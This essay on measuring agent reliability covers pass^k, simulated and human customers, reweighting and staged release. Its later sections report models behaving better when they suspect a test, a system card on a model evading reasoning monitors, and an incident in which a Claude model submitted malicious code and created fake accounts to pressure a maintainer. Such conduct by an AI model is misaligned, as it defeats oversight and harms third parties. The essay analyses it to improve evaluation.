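An agent that always fails on a third of tasks and always passes the rest has the same average pass rate as one that fails a third of the time on every task. Researchers distinguish them with pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For a single task with pass rate q, the probability is q^k. Given N recorded attempts at the task, the unbiased estimate of q^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only passes. With k = N = 20, a task counts as 1 if every attempt passed and 0 otherwise.

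Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, present Thinkingbox, a Microsoft benchmark of 507 business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or refunding an order. They ran each model 20 times on every task. In the first published results, which appeared in Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, GPT-5.4 led with an average of 65.36 percent, and it passed 25.25 percent of tasks in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 has since taken the lead:

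| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed 1 to 19 times | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

If GPT-5.4 had the same 65.36 percent pass rate on every task, its chance of passing a given task 20 times in a row would be 0.6536^20, or 0.02 percent. It would then probably not do this on any of the 507 tasks, but it did on 128, so its pass rates must differ greatly between tasks.

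The counts are safer to compare than the paper's pass^20 figures, which seem to mix two formulas. Claude Opus 5's figure of 47.53 percent equals 241/507. GPT-5.4's figure of 30.62 percent is well above 128/507 (25.25 percent) because it uses (c/N)^k, which gives a task with 19 passes out of 20 a partial credit of 0.36.

Because the tasks differ so much, repeating the same tasks adds little to the precision of the average. Li and colleagues report a standard error of 1.91 points for Claude Opus 5 after 10,140 runs. About 610 runs on independently drawn tasks would have given the same precision.

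GPT-5.4's pass^20 of 25.25 percent is its chance of serving 20 customers in a row correctly when they all bring the same task. If each customer brings a randomly chosen task, the chance is 0.02 percent. The first figure is higher because GPT-5.4's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, which can help a shop that recognises those tasks and sends them to a human. Kimi-K3's failures are spread much more widely than GPT-6 Astra's, although the two models have similar averages.

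Twenty passes do not prove that a task is safe either, because by the formula for clean records they are consistent with a pass rate as low as 0.86. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks, states that pass^k predicts future attempts only if attempts at the same task are independent and the agent's configuration stays fixed.

Differences between tasks also limit the fitted Markov chains in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, which derives pass^k from a single chain. If repeats are independent, that chain's pass^k is its success probability raised to the power k. A chain fitted to all of GPT-5.4's Thinkingbox runs together would therefore predict a pass^k of about 0.02 percent instead of 25 percent.

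### Is a benchmark with error bars already statistical model checking?

There is a good case that Thinkingbox qualifies as statistical model checking. Its requirement is precise because a program compares the final database with the correct one and rejects any missing or extra change, though in 30 tasks a language model also judges the final message. Every attempt starts from the same records in an isolated session, and the result includes an error estimate. The requirement "the conversation ends with these records" would be easy to write in temporal logic. Statistical model checking also doesn't require a realistic distribution. Zuliani and colleagues chose the fault rates for their fuel controller themselves, and their study is a standard example of the method.

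The objection concerns where the tasks come from. The fuel controller's distribution is a program, so anyone can draw another run from it and see what the result assumes. Thinkingbox's designers never defined a population of tasks, so there is no equivalent way to draw a 508th. They based the tasks on confidential company cases and excluded those with ambiguous goals or several defensible outcomes. Li and colleagues say that the tasks are not a representative sample of office work. Miller's error bars assume that questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Milletarì and Kundu make a similar assumption and warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

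Whether the benchmark counts as statistical model checking depends on the claim it is used to support. It does for a claim about the average over these 507 tasks, because the distribution is known. Hoeffding's inequality holds even when pass rates differ between tasks, and it puts Claude Opus 5's score within 1.4 points of that average at 95 percent confidence. For a claim about a wider population of tasks, the sample size is the number of tasks, so the margin grows to 6.0 points, and even that margin is valid only if the designers drew the tasks at random from that population. The benchmark gives no bound on how the refund agent will perform with its customers.

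### Customers played by language models

In Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4-mini also plays the customer for every agent. Its instructions are to reveal facts such as an order number only when asked, to invent nothing and to keep the same goal. It can send at most ten follow-up messages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this simulated customer never misremembers a detail, changes its mind or becomes uncooperative.

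They also audited 19,390 of the simulator's messages for contradictions and for unsupported claims that could affect the outcome. Two language-model judges found such faults in 6.3 percent. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of these verdicts, so the true share may be nearer 3 percent. The share the judges flagged ranged from 0.4 percent with one agent to 23.9 percent with another. Using the same simulator therefore does not guarantee that every agent faces equally reliable customers.

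A different simulator can change the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Its success rate was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did.

They then recruited people to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in five runs with a simulated customer, so the average success rate in those runs was 50 percent. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2 percent. The differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks that it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks that it had passed three times out of five.

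Some of this pattern is probably due to chance. A task with a true pass rate of 20 percent has a 33 percent chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just difficult. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences between groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single simulated customer cannot represent both groups. The gap was wider among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1 and 33.4 percent.

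*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent of the time, though the highest of many results is usually partly due to chance. Princeton HAL lists faults in 24 of these tasks, but the people and the simulators faced the same faults.

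The simulated customers were easier to help. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages, compared with 15.3 percent for people. Short messages made up 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0 percent of people's. Simulators also tended to give more details at once and complain less about mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt to make one simulator more human, some features improved, but the success rates measured with it moved further from those measured with people. Even the human results may differ from real use, because the participants were acting out written instructions and had no money at stake.

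Checking the simulator itself is difficult. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested four sets of checks on a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback. All four missed the bias, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

The shop can instead have people play a random subset of the tasks and use the difference between their results and the simulated ones to correct the simulated score, as Badithela and colleagues did for robots. Zhou and colleagues also recommend repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, with both easy and hard tasks from each field.

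### Attackers

Impostors choose their messages deliberately, so tests with random messages can understate the risk. If one wording in 1,000 always persuades the agent to skip the identity check, the agent passes 99.9 percent of tests with random wordings, but an impostor who knows that wording succeeds every time. As with the open choices in a Markov decision process, p is undefined until someone specifies how the attacker chooses.

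Repeated attempts help attackers too. If a trick works 1 percent of the time, an impostor who can start 100 independent conversations has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For attacks, the shop should measure the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Attackers can also share a trick that works, which may make a rare kind of conversation common within a day.

The shop can restore a fixed distribution by specifying the attacker, for example as a particular attack program that can start up to 100 conversations and learn from each reply. Each run is one full campaign, and the agent passes if it never issues an unauthorised refund. After 299 independent campaigns with no unauthorised refund, the shop could say with 95 percent confidence that this program succeeds in fewer than 1 percent of campaigns. A cleverer attacker might still succeed every time. The block in the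 payment program described earlier would stop every attacker who has not passed the identity check, but not one who has passed it by deception.

### Models that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it follows the refund rule with probability 0.999 when it suspects a test and 0.98 when it does not. If it suspects a test in 60 percent of test conversations, the measured p is about 0.991, which meets a threshold of 0.99. If it suspects one in only 5 percent of real conversations, p in use is about 0.981.

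OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. It also reports that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings concern behaviour during tests, so they do not measure how differently the model acts in real use.

In an unplanned incident during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The institute says that no harm resulted. In an analysis published in October, it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when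 asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

The result counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, unless it did not believe what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said they were being tested. Their lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour, greater suspicion or both. A model can also suspect a test without saying so, so comparing runs with and without such remarks would not establish the cause.

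### Sampling from real use and reweighting

The most direct remedy is to draw test cases at random from the shop's real conversations. But the customer in a recording was answering someone else's questions, and the new agent may ask different ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* notes that a replay has to preserve the customer's original needs while responding to a different agent. The shop could use the real opening message and order records, and have a person or a simulator continue from there. Past conversations also cannot show how customers will behave once they know a language model handles refunds.

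If the shop knows how real use differs from its test, it can reweight the results. Consider again the agent that follows the rule in 99.9 percent of conversations with honest customers and 60 percent of those with impostors. In the test, one conversation in 100 involved an impostor, but in use it is one in five. The shop gives each group its share in real use:

0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.919

A test of 5,000 conversations with the original mix contains about 50 impostors, and the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With 2,500 conversations of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.2 points. The shop should therefore test many conversations of a rare but dangerous kind, then reduce their weight in the estimate.

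Reweighting corrects only for the groups the shop has identified. It can't supply results for a group that was missing from the test, and it fails if real impostors are more skilful than the testers who played them.

### Bounds for a stated amount of shift

The shop may know only that real use will differ somewhat from the test. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between any event's probability in the test and its probability in real use. The agent following the rule is one such event, so if the distance is at most 0.02 and the test shows that p is at least 0.97, then p in real use is at least 0.95.

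This bound is often too weak to be useful. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o and people differed by 34 percentage points in the share of their messages that were polite. The distance between their messages is therefore at least 0.34, which would reduce a lower bound of 0.97 to 0.63 or less. The bound is this low because it allows for the unlikely case in which the agent fails whenever a customer is less polite than the simulator. A model could also use any such difference between simulated and real customers to recognise a test.

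Another approach assumes a limit on how much more common each kind of conversation can become. If no kind is more than G times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most G times the rate in the test. In the impostor example, G is 20 and the failure rate in the test is 0.5 percent, so the limit for real use is 10 percent. The actual rate is 8.1 percent. If another 1 percent of real conversations might be of a new kind, the shop can add one percentage point to the limit.

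These calculations show how much change a test result can withstand. An agent with a proven failure rate below 0.1 percent would stay below 2 percent even if its riskiest conversations became 20 times as common. But the test data cannot show whether 20 is a realistic limit. The shop has to justify that number from what it knows about its customers, and check it once the agent is in use.

### Staged release and monitoring

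In a staged release, the shop gives the agent a small, randomly chosen share of real conversations and increases the share as evidence accumulates. These conversations come from the distribution the agent will face in full use, though that distribution may change. Random selection matters because customers who volunteer to try a new agent may be more patient than the rest.

A larger first stage gathers evidence faster but exposes more customers to failures each day. Suppose the shop has 1,000 conversations a day and needs 2,995 without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. This takes about 300 days if the agent handles 1 percent of conversations and 30 days if it handles 10 percent. If the agent actually fails once in 100 conversations, the smaller stage exposes one customer to a failure every ten days on average, and the larger stage exposes one a day. A person could approve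 each refund during the first stage, which would prevent most of the harm while still letting the shop record what the agent tried to do.

Staff will probably look at the results every day, so the shop needs one of the methods that allow continuous inspection. The overall pass rate is also slow to show a recent change. If 99 percent of the first 50,000 conversations pass but only 95 percent of the next 1,000 do, the overall rate falls only to 98.9 percent. The shop should therefore also test recent conversations separately and divide the permitted error among those tests.

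Monitoring depends on the shop knowing what happened. In a test, the shop knows which customers are impostors, but in real use it may not learn of a fraudulent refund until the real customer complains weeks later, and it may never learn of some frauds. Attackers may also wait until the agent handles more conversations or larger refunds. The shop can limit the damage by capping refunds at each stage, auditing a random sample of apparently successful conversations, and waiting for late complaints before it expands the release.
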